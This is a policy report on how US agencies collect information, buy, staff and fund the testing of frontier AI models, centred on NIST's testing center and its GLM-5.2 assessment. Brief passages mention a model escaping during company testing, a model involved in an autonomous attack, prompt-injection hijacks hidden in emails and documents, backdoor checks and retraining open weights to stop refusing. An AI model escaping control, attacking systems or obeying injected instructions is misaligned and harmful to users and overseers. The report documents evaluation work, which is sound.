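Several other ways of getting information are exempt:

- a request to a single company
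- questions at a public hearing
- an open call for comments
- facts that an agency's employee or agent observes directly
- an investigation of a particular company, once the agency has opened a case file on it

NIST's testing center, renamed CAISSI in 2026, uses open calls. NIST is taking comments on one of the center's draft guides until February 22, 2027. But answering an open call is voluntary, and respondents choose what to discuss. Testing a model probably also falls outside the Act, because the evaluators observe the model directly. The Act is therefore a bigger obstacle to surveys and incident reporting than to evaluation. A standard federal form for AI incidents would normally need OMB clearance, even if companies filed it voluntarily, and so would any revision to the form. The agency could ask individual follow-up questions to clarify an answer without going back to OMB.

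The Congressional Research Service's *Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA)* explains that Congress set up the review office to spare the public unnecessary paperwork. The office considers whether an agency can process the information "in a useful and timely fashion". That is a good test for anyone who wants to collect AI incident reports, and the agency imagined earlier, with two analysts for 200 reports a month, would struggle to pass it. But four months is a long time for an agency to wait for approval when it wants to write to only seven companies.

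### Faster routes

A cooperative research and development agreement lets a federal laboratory work with an outside partner without holding a competition. Under a 1986 law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay the partner. The partner can pay the laboratory. In March 2026 the testing center signed such an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets people run an evaluation while keeping the model, data or test questions secret (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026)). These agreements suit a partner with its own funding, or an AI company that wants the government to test its model. The commercial testing firm in the example would usually want to be paid.

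An agency that has to pay may be able to use an "other transaction", an agreement exempt from most of the FAR. Congress has given this power only to certain agencies, and the Defense Department uses it most. The parties can negotiate terms from scratch, which helps when nobody knows how much testing a model will need. But they still have to negotiate, and the test system still needs an authority to operate.

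Often the easiest solution is to use something another office has already bought. GSA negotiates standing contracts with many suppliers, and a team can order under one of them instead of running a full competition. The team can also work on another agency's approved platform. Some steps can also overlap. Veterans Affairs clarified in July 2026 that a cloud company can win a contract before it has FedRAMP certification (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

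The government is also rewriting the FAR. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut it back to roughly what statutes require. Statutes require competition, so the rewrite can remove steps that officials have added but not competition itself. It is still unclear how many days this will save. AI might speed up the scoring of bids, but no federal acquisition rule governs using it that way, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

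### What a buyer can learn about a model

The government also buys from AI companies, and it can make testing a condition of the sale. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly signed a license forbidding any "test or review" of the AI product it was buying. The vendor dropped the restrictions after last-minute negotiations. A federal agency could hardly have accepted such a term for a high-stakes system, because OMB tells agencies to make sure their contracts allow them to test.

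GSA went further in October 2026 with a standard contract clause for government purchases of large language models. The clause allows automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and lets the government suspend its use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. The clause also overrides the vendor's terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

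Under the clause, the government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said it was unclear what that meant (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, thinks parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the government market. If enough of them stayed away, the government would lose the leverage the clause depends on.

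An agency gains little from a right to test AI systems if it has nobody who can run the tests. In March 2026 the testing center agreed to help GSA evaluate models for USAi, a shared platform where federal agencies can try and adopt AI systems. The center will help GSA and other agencies develop ways to measure the models' performance and security in the work that staff actually do, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). GSA adds that the center will supply testing tools and advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and that the two agencies will write checklists for others. In their announcements, neither agency commits a budget or promises to publish results.

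This kind of testing could show that a model gives wrong answers about benefits, leaks data, or behaves differently after an update. It should also avoid one weakness of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues criticize, which use fixed questions and miss how people really use a product.

But a customer normally has only black-box access, and it has no right to models that the company keeps for its own use. If a model escaped during the company's own testing, the seven-day notice probably would not apply, because the purchased product would not have changed. An agency that checks how well a model summarizes case files also learns little about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

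FedRAMP certification covers the security of a service, not what the model might do, so it doesn't fill this gap. In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through its already authorized ChatGPT Enterprise service. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier.

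### How much the rules delay monitoring

The evidence for these delays is uneven. FedRAMP's backlog is well documented, largely because FedRAMP published unflattering figures about itself. The Defense Department's contract times are measured, and the 60-day periods for questionnaires are set by law. The figure of two to three years for a complete FedRAMP approval is weaker evidence because it is what new companies could expect, not an average of actual approval times. The estimate of 12 to 18 months for a product review comes from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that wanted faster reviews. Claims about how long an authority to operate takes, or how much time other transaction agreements save, are mostly made without supporting evidence.

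Documented cases of any of these rules delaying a frontier model test are also hard to find. The testing center assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026. Anyone can download these open-weight models, so an office with approved computers can test them without buying access.

The team in the example could test the model in February if its agency already has a cloud account, an authority to operate that covers the new tests, and a contractor on call. If the agency has none of these, the team will probably miss February, and speeding up any one approval would not be enough because the team would still be waiting for the others. An office that tests a model every month completes most of these steps once and then reuses the results, so the buying and security rules burden new offices the most.

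The questionnaire is different because each new set of questions needs its own clearance. The Paperwork Reduction Act is therefore an obstacle to sending the questions by February. Even a faster review may not get the team answers, since the developers can ignore an approved questionnaire unless another law requires them to reply.

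## Technical staff and the record on earlier AI mandates

Keeping a list of the AI systems the government uses should be easier than testing a company's model or tracking its chips. The agencies already have the systems, so they need little from outside companies, and the list fits in a spreadsheet. US agencies have been required to publish such lists since December 2020, but many did not. The reasons are relevant to how agencies would handle harder tasks.

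### The Stanford study

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined how well agencies had carried out three legal mandates. A 2019 executive order on AI leadership required agencies to support AI research and to plan how they would regulate AI. A December 2020 order on trustworthy AI required them to publish inventories of their own AI uses. The AI in Government Act of 2020 mostly assigned tasks to OMB and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

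The Stanford researchers listed every instruction in the three texts except one whose deadline had not yet passed. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that someone had carried out each of the other 45. They counted reports that came out late and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where an instruction was vague.

| Mandate | Instructions | Carried out | Not carried out | Unclear |
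|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order (2019) | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Trustworthy AI order (2020) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The researchers could confirm that only 27 percent of the instructions had been carried out. The true share could be much higher, since many instructions did not require anyone to publish anything. But the seven clear failures include all four of the Act's deadlines. OPM missed two of those deadlines, one for creating an official job category for AI specialists and one for estimating how many each agency needed, so the government also failed to measure its own staff shortage.

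The study then looked at two of the requirements agency by agency. By the researchers' estimate, 41 agencies had until May 2021 to publish a plan for regulating AI. Eighteen months after the deadline, five had done so. The Energy Department's plan had "None" in every section, while the health department's listed 11 laws that allow it to regulate AI.

Of 220 agencies, 168 had not published an inventory of their AI uses. Some of them may have had no AI to list, so the researchers also checked 49 agencies that an earlier survey had found using it, and 23 of those had published nothing. Some published inventories had obvious gaps. The Department of Homeland Security left out the facial recognition system that its border agency uses on travelers, although the agency has a public website about it.

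Lawrence and colleagues conclude that agencies lacked technical experts, committed leaders and enough staff. They also blame vague orders. The 2020 order did not list the agencies it covered, defined AI very broadly, and left unclear whether an agency without any AI had to file. They can't rule out other explanations. Agencies may be slow to obey a president who is about to leave office, and the 2020 order came a month after President Trump lost the election. Agencies may also neglect a task that has little to do with their main work. The study measured what agencies published, not how many experts they had, so the staff shortage is an interpretation rather than a finding.

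### The inventories since 2022

The inventories have grown quickly since then, but they are still unreliable. GAO checked 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found complete information in five. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 21 agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023, and 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 in 2025. Some of the growth probably comes from clearer reporting instructions. Agencies also count differently. Some listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI, occasionally several times. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and only one called it high-impact.

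Agencies have to describe how they test and monitor systems labeled high-impact, and people need this information to judge whether the systems are safe. In 2025 it was incomplete for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in use.

Some agencies are years behind on their AI inventories. MeriTalk reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, and that its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Internal Revenue Service's inventory was incomplete and that staff cuts had left the agency without enough skilled people to develop or support new AI tools.

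### Pay and hiring rules

Most white-collar federal employees are paid under the General Schedule, which has 15 grades. Brookings puts the bottom of grade 12 at around $100,000 a year and the top of grade 15 at just under $190,000, depending on location. For a critical post, an agency can ask OPM to approve up to $253,100. OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) acknowledges that even this limit has not kept pace with what companies pay for certain exceptional skills. The president can approve higher salaries, and in 2026 authorized up to $400,000 for as many as 400 people. Those jobs involve running investment programs in areas such as critical minerals, not testing AI.

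Still, pay may not be the main reason technologists leave. Federal technologists told Brookings that the lack of promotions was a bigger problem. Someone who reaches the top technical job in an office often has to move sideways to another agency or leave for a private company.

The standard hiring process is slow. An agency advertises the job, rates and ranks the applicants, gives veterans preference, and then interviews and chooses. LawAI's *US Tech Force* puts the total at about 100 days. A security clearance typically takes another two to six months, sometimes more. If the clearance starts only after the agency chooses someone, a person who applies on January 1 will typically start work between June and October, when a frontier model released in January may well be out of date.

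Agencies have two main ways to shorten the hiring process. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the ranking and the veterans' preference when candidates are scarce, and Government Executive (2024) reported that OPM had extended it to certain AI jobs across the government. Schedule A appointments, which are often temporary, also avoid the formal ranking. About a third of the AI job advertisements that Brookings studied used a faster route, compared with 17 percent of those for other technical jobs. Neither route speeds up the clearance, although an agency can grant an interim clearance and let the person start.

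Temporary jobs such as fellowships attract people who don't want a government career, but these people leave after a year or two and take what they have learned with them. Former fellows who want to stay in government generally have to compete for permanent jobs like other applicants. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse 2026) describes a House bill from November 2026 that would speed up their move into permanent jobs.

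The conflict-of-interest rules are a particular problem for AI monitoring. Federal employees can't take outside pay for their government work or act on matters in which they have a financial stake. An engineer who holds OpenAI shares could probably help modernize a benefits website, but might have to sell the shares before testing an OpenAI model. The rule has a good purpose, since a tester who owns part of the company has a reason to overlook its faults. But ethics offices decide case by case, so a candidate may accept the job without knowing whether they will have to sell.

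### From the AI hiring drive to Tech Force

The October 2023 executive order that made AI companies report on their largest models also started a hiring drive. Agencies hired about 250 people in its first year, according to LawAI, and planned to hire 500 more by September 2025. The number of technical job advertisements mentioning AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, but that was still only about 8 percent of all technical advertisements.

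After revoking the order, President Trump cut the federal workforce. From January 2025 to January 2026, 386,826 people left it and about 122,000 joined, according to Fortune (2026). Recent hires, who included many of the new AI staff, were easier to dismiss because they were often still on probation. Brookings could not determine how many of the new AI staff left. In March 2025 GSA closed 18F, a unit of engineers and designers who had built software for other agencies and helped them buy it sensibly.

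The government was recruiting again by December 2025, when OPM announced Tech Force, which would place 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, in agencies for two years. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that almost 20,000 technology employees had left during the cuts. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had said that the 1,000 could be in place as early as the end of March. By May, agencies had hired up to 200, of whom 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), so the program had brought in about one technologist for every 40 who left.

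Tech Force did not lack applicants. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies in June that 1,829 qualified technology candidates from Tech Force and other programs were available to hire immediately. Pay was not an obvious obstacle either, since Tech Force fellows earn $150,000 to $200,000, while an older program for young technologists started them at $86,000 in Washington.

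The delays seem to have come mostly from the agencies. OPM tests and screens the candidates, but each agency must choose its hires, complete the paperwork and pay the salaries from its existing budget. Kupor said agencies' personnel officers were confused about which rules applied and were not used to hiring from a central list. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained about how long it takes a new hire to start. Pete Waterman, the director of FedRAMP, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and GSA temporarily put him on leave afterward. The Presidential Management Fellows, an older program with a similar design, had the same weakness. Over its last ten years, about half of its finalists never got a federal job.

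The Justice Department has approved letting managers on leave from technology companies keep their deferred pay, such as shares they are due to receive later, while they work for Tech Force. That removes one obstacle to recruiting them, though it worries ethics experts. The arrangement would be harder to defend for people who test their own employer's models. But Tech Force concentrates on modernizing government systems, and LawAI notes that the program's list of projects does not explicitly include evaluating AI models.

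### Staff, leadership or priority

If agencies failed to publish inventories and plans because they lacked staff, they should have improved only after hiring, but if they failed because no senior official cared, pressure alone should have been enough to get them published.

Bad publicity probably helped get some agencies to act. Lawrence and colleagues released a first version of their study in December 2022, and by the time the final paper came out in August 2023, at least eight agencies had published an inventory or an explanation. The hiring drive had not yet begun, so new AI staff can't account for this. Some of these agencies may have been about to publish anyway.

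Compliance improved much more in 2024, when OMB told agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan for managing their own use of AI. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* that 30 of 35 large agencies had published a plan or declared that they used no AI. The earlier figure of five out of 41 covers a different group of agencies, but both groups include the 15 cabinet departments. Three of those departments had published the earlier plan, and all 15 published the new one.

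Agencies managed this with little extra money. About two-thirds requested no money specifically for AI in their budgets for the following year. Excluding the Defense Department, those that did requested an average of $270,000 for the chief AI officer's operations, which is less than IFP's estimate of the cost of one technical employee. Most of the publicly named chief AI officers (89 percent) already had another job.

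This suggests that publishing a document depended mainly on whether agencies made it a priority. Old computers are unlikely to have been the obstacle, because the inventory was an Excel workbook that agencies filled in and uploaded.

Agencies' AI plans and inventories often lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that filed full plans in 2024, only nine explained how they put safeguards on generative AI into practice. Two-thirds named obstacles to using AI responsibly, most often money, expertise and technical infrastructure, which may include old IT. Agencies reported 69 percent more uses in their 2025 inventories than in 2024, despite losing technology staff, but most entries for high-impact systems were incomplete. Officials need to understand a system to describe how it might fail, but not to list it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials said they also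 had trouble finding technical experts to judge AI contractors' proposals.

The case that staffing limits quality is weaker than the case for priority, because nobody has compared agencies with many experts to similar agencies with few. An agency might also leave the risk section blank because nobody punishes it for doing so. White House attention, clearer instructions and the hiring drive all came at about the same time, so any of them may have contributed to the improvement in 2024. Leadership and priority are almost impossible to separate in this evidence, because a senior official who cares about a task both leads it and gives it priority. Such an official can also move staff to the task, so even a real shortage of people may partly result from a choice about where to assign them.

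White House pressure would probably help evaluations less than it helped the plans. A chief information officer with a second title can sign a plan, but testing a frontier model takes engineers who can spend weeks on it.

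## The US center for testing AI models

Most of the engineers who test frontier models for the US government work in a small center at NIST that has had three names in three years.

### Three names

The Biden administration announced the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. For fiscal year 2024 Congress gave NIST up to $10 million to set it up, but cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12 percent, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute that year.

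In early 2025 the institute seemed vulnerable to DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, because most of its staff were still on probation. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported in March that the institute had so far avoided cuts because of objections in Congress, support from technology companies and the technical skills of its staff. Musk's AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute.

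In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It stayed at NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as the AI industry's main government contact for testing. The new mandate emphasized national security and foreign models more than before. A month later the administration's AI Action Plan listed many tasks for the center. The plan only says what agencies should do, as IFP points out, so it is not binding.

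In the fall of 2026, the center took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports. NIST kept the sentence describing the center's main role but changed "AI" to "SI".

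### Agreements and tests

The center's main tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are to sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, and assess foreign models, including whether they contain backdoors. The tests focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. The center, which is not a regulator, also helps companies write voluntary standards and argues abroad against foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome.

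In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's new priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why.

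The center gets more access from American developers than an ordinary customer would. For its tests of hacking skills in mid-2026, it used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without the outer filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models still had the refusals the companies had trained into them. Otherwise the center had only black-box access in these tests.

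### How the center tested GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on June 16, 2026. The center finished its assessment 22 days later, on July 8, and published it on July 17, according to CAISI (2026).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how engineers set up the model for testing. They downloaded it from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers with three recent types of Nvidia chip. They chose a compressed version that stores the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to use that version for its own customers. To check for mistakes in the set-up, they repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and got the same results.

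Next they gave the model nine sets of problems. For tasks with many steps they used Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI, which lets a model run a command and use the result to select its next step. Each task had a limit, such as 300 messages.

The hardest hacking test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build an attack. It earns points for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to running any program the attacker likes. In another test, PortBench, the model must rewrite a program in a different language, and hidden tests check the new version. The center wrote PortBench and keeps it secret so developers can't train their models on it.

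| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks | 21% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39% | 71% | 66% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition math | 99% | 100% | 100% |

All three models answer nearly every science and math question correctly, so those tests now barely distinguish them. The models differ more in hacking and programming.

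To turn many scores into one, the center uses a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the probability that the model solves the task is one half. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 sets of problems. The center reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve the task about 91 percent of the time. A single score can hide the difference between a model's strong math and weak hacking, so the center also scores hacking separately.

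By these measures, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The engineers also tested how easily someone could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, and in more detail. While the model worked as an office assistant, the engineers tried to hijack it with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded, though attacks that software had refined over many rounds did better.

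The misuse results are a lower bound, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. The ability scores also depend on the engineers' choices. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in math without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. On a popular programming test, the center's scores tend to be lower than other testers', and it suspects that its own instructions, tools and budgets are the cause.

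Independent tests are useful even when a developer publishes its own. DeepSeek's figures for its V4 Pro model, from April 2026, put it about two months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. The center chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek would have found it hard to prepare for those two.

The GLM-5.2 assessment contains no figures for staff or cost. The model ran on rented chips, so the work did not require a government data center. It clearly required people who can run a very large model this way, who know how attackers exploit software, and who understand the statistics.

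Access mattered more when the center and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, before Moonshot had released the weights. They published results on July 23, a week after Moonshot introduced the model. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of hacking tests, and they based their overall hacking score only on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

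### The center's budget

Several figures for the center's budget are in circulation. They mostly agree once one knows what each refers to.

| Amount | What it refers to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation from Congress for fiscal year 2026 | Approved, as an upper limit |
| $10 million | Award from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 | Announced in July 2024 |
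| $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of the award | Available in fiscal year 2026 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | In the House as of July 2026 |
| $28 million | The president's request for fiscal year 2027 | With Congress as of June 2026 |
| $100 million | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Not yet introduced as of July 2026 |

The $15 million was a temporary peak, because the award was due to end with fiscal year 2026 in September. This also explains why journalists disagree about how much smaller the center's budget is than UK AISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer puts it at $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much.

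*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked for an increase from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027. IFP gives $27 million for the same request, but Gates and Szakal work at NIST, so their figure is probably better. They do not explain why the starting point is $11 million instead of $10 million. The request would also cut NIST's laboratory programs from $844 million to $729 million, which makes the increase look more generous.

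IFP estimates that a minimal version of the center would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything in the AI Action Plan $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-wrote the $100 million draft, has said the center probably needs close to that much, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

At IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $28 million for 80, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

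### Why an IT fund paid for AI testing

The Technology Modernization Fund exists to replace old systems. The other award in the same announcement fits that purpose, giving the Energy Department $3.8 million to rebuild a 15-year-old portal that emergency teams use to read radiation data.

The AI Safety Institute was less than a year old and had no legacy systems to replace. GSA justified the award in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* by saying that agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, which it called a gap in the government's technological infrastructure. Shared tests would spare each agency from developing its own, and GSA expected them to save billions of dollars. GSA was therefore funding AI testing as a service to agencies that were modernizing. IFP notes that the award's stated purpose was narrower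 than the center's later mandate, though it included testing models for dangerous capabilities.

It is unclear whether the center has to repay the award. IFP and Transformer call it a loan. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, called it a "one-time grant". GSA's announcement calls it an "investment" and gives no repayment terms. If the center has to repay all of it, the award mainly delayed the expense, and the repayments could take up a good part of a $10 million budget.

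Either way, the award was a poor substitute for a regular budget, because an office that can count on extra money for only two years can rent chips but will find it harder to offer permanent jobs. Stevens and Obernolte had asked Congress for another $10 million in regular funding, but Congress did not provide it.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, but he was out within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the paperwork to start. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

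Fall, who had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department did not explain the circumstances, according to CyberScoop, and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, the acting head. The center still had no permanent director in early November.

The government chose Burns, who was qualified and willing to take the job, and then reversed its decision. Slow hiring and low pay, which are common problems for federal technology offices, don't explain the removal.

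### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are unusually good at hacking, which alarmed the administration in the spring of 2026. The government was badly prepared. IFP reports that weeks after Anthropic released the first Mythos model to selected organizations, the cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access to it.

On June 12 Anthropic announced that it had received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The department had imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic took the models offline. NDTV reports that the restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said Anthropic had dealt with the government's safety concerns.

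The center exists for this kind of decision and is part of the department that made it. It seems to have tested the model a few days before the block. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and Wiles helped reopen talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Fall held technical meetings with the company. Transformer concludes that the center's tests had little influence, and that the center also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

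These accounts depend heavily on unnamed officials, who may not know what persuaded the decision-makers. The tests may have influenced the decision through a briefing that no reporter heard about. Still, no law required anyone to wait for the center's results or to explain ignoring them.

### Executive Order 14409 and the halt in publishing

On June 2, ten days before Anthropic's announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). A developer would share a model up to 30 days before giving it to other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

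The order gave much of the work to other agencies, telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA has the main say over which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, and its director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. This arrangement makes some sense because the NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does, and a detailed account of what a model can break into would interest foreign spies. But the center had published more on hacking than on any other subject, and its own tests are unclassified.

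A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public learns. In a letter of June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, welcomed the NSA's role but asked the administration to let the center keep publishing where possible, because outside researchers build on its work and businesses rely on its warnings about Chinese models (Budd, 2026).

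The center has published some work since the reported order, so ABC News's November report that it had stopped publishing its research was too strong. Its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out in July. NIST also lists a guide to handling incidents during AI training and testing, the draft guide now open for comment, and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

The center has continued its work on Chinese models and general guidance. All the assessments of particular models that NIST has listed since June concern Chinese ones. The public learns something about American models from these, because the GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 for comparison. But the center does not tell the public whether a new American model is safe to release, which the agreements with developers were meant to help the government find out.

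### Closer to the White House

In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to one Commerce official, Lutnick had six months earlier invited the two men to help run the center. In November ABC News, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials from the center had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office.

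Critics fear that the center will lose its independence. The White House wants American AI companies to succeed and could soften or suppress a finding that a popular model is dangerous. Developers might also share less with testers whose reports go straight to politicians, especially developers on bad terms with the administration, as Anthropic has been.

Others think the move could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information, which first reported the move, that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The events of June support this, because the center had technical knowledge about Mythos but people outside the center decided the matter.

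The center was not very independent to begin with. The Burns affair and the halt in publishing both happened while it reported to NIST in the usual way. So it probably has less independence to lose than the critics suggest, and it could gain some influence in exchange. But being consulted matters less if the testers learn to avoid unwelcome results, and outsiders can't check for this while the results stay secret. Two signs to look for are whether the center publishes a critical assessment of an American model and whether the White House ever delays a release because of the center's tests.

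### Bills to put the center into law

The center exists because successive administrations wanted it to, and Lutnick could change its name and mandate by announcement. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee worked on in late June 2026, would write the center's tasks into law. The bill would also raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST.

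Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to another department. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling a company that its product is unsafe. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security. The draft Great American AI Act would take the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license private auditors of AI models. In July another group of House members proposed audits by firms that the department would accredit, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

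Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the AI Security and Innovation Act would let the center do what it already does "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Establishing the center in law would make it harder to abolish and might help it recruit. It would not by itself have saved Burns's job or ensured that the center kept publishing reports, unless the law also protected the director from dismissal or required publication. To let the center test an unwilling company's models, a law would have to oblige developers to submit them.

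### What limited the center

Old computers did not hold the center back. It rents recent chips, uses free modern software and assessed a large new model in about three weeks. The technical problems on record are small, such as a failed run that kept one test out of the DeepSeek cost comparison. NIST's buildings need work. Gates and Szakal list $7.7 million for heating and cooling, $5.5 million for elevators and $5.5 million for emergency repairs in the 2027 request, but none of the projects they name is for the center. Transformer's article lists the center's shortages as money, authority and influence, and IFP writes about money, but neither mentions outdated IT.

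The center's staff is small, but Transformer reports that people in Washington widely regard it as one of the strongest technical teams there. It includes Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. UK AISI has more than three times as many people. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that the center found. The center may have reported problems privately, so this is only rough evidence that it does less than UK AISI.

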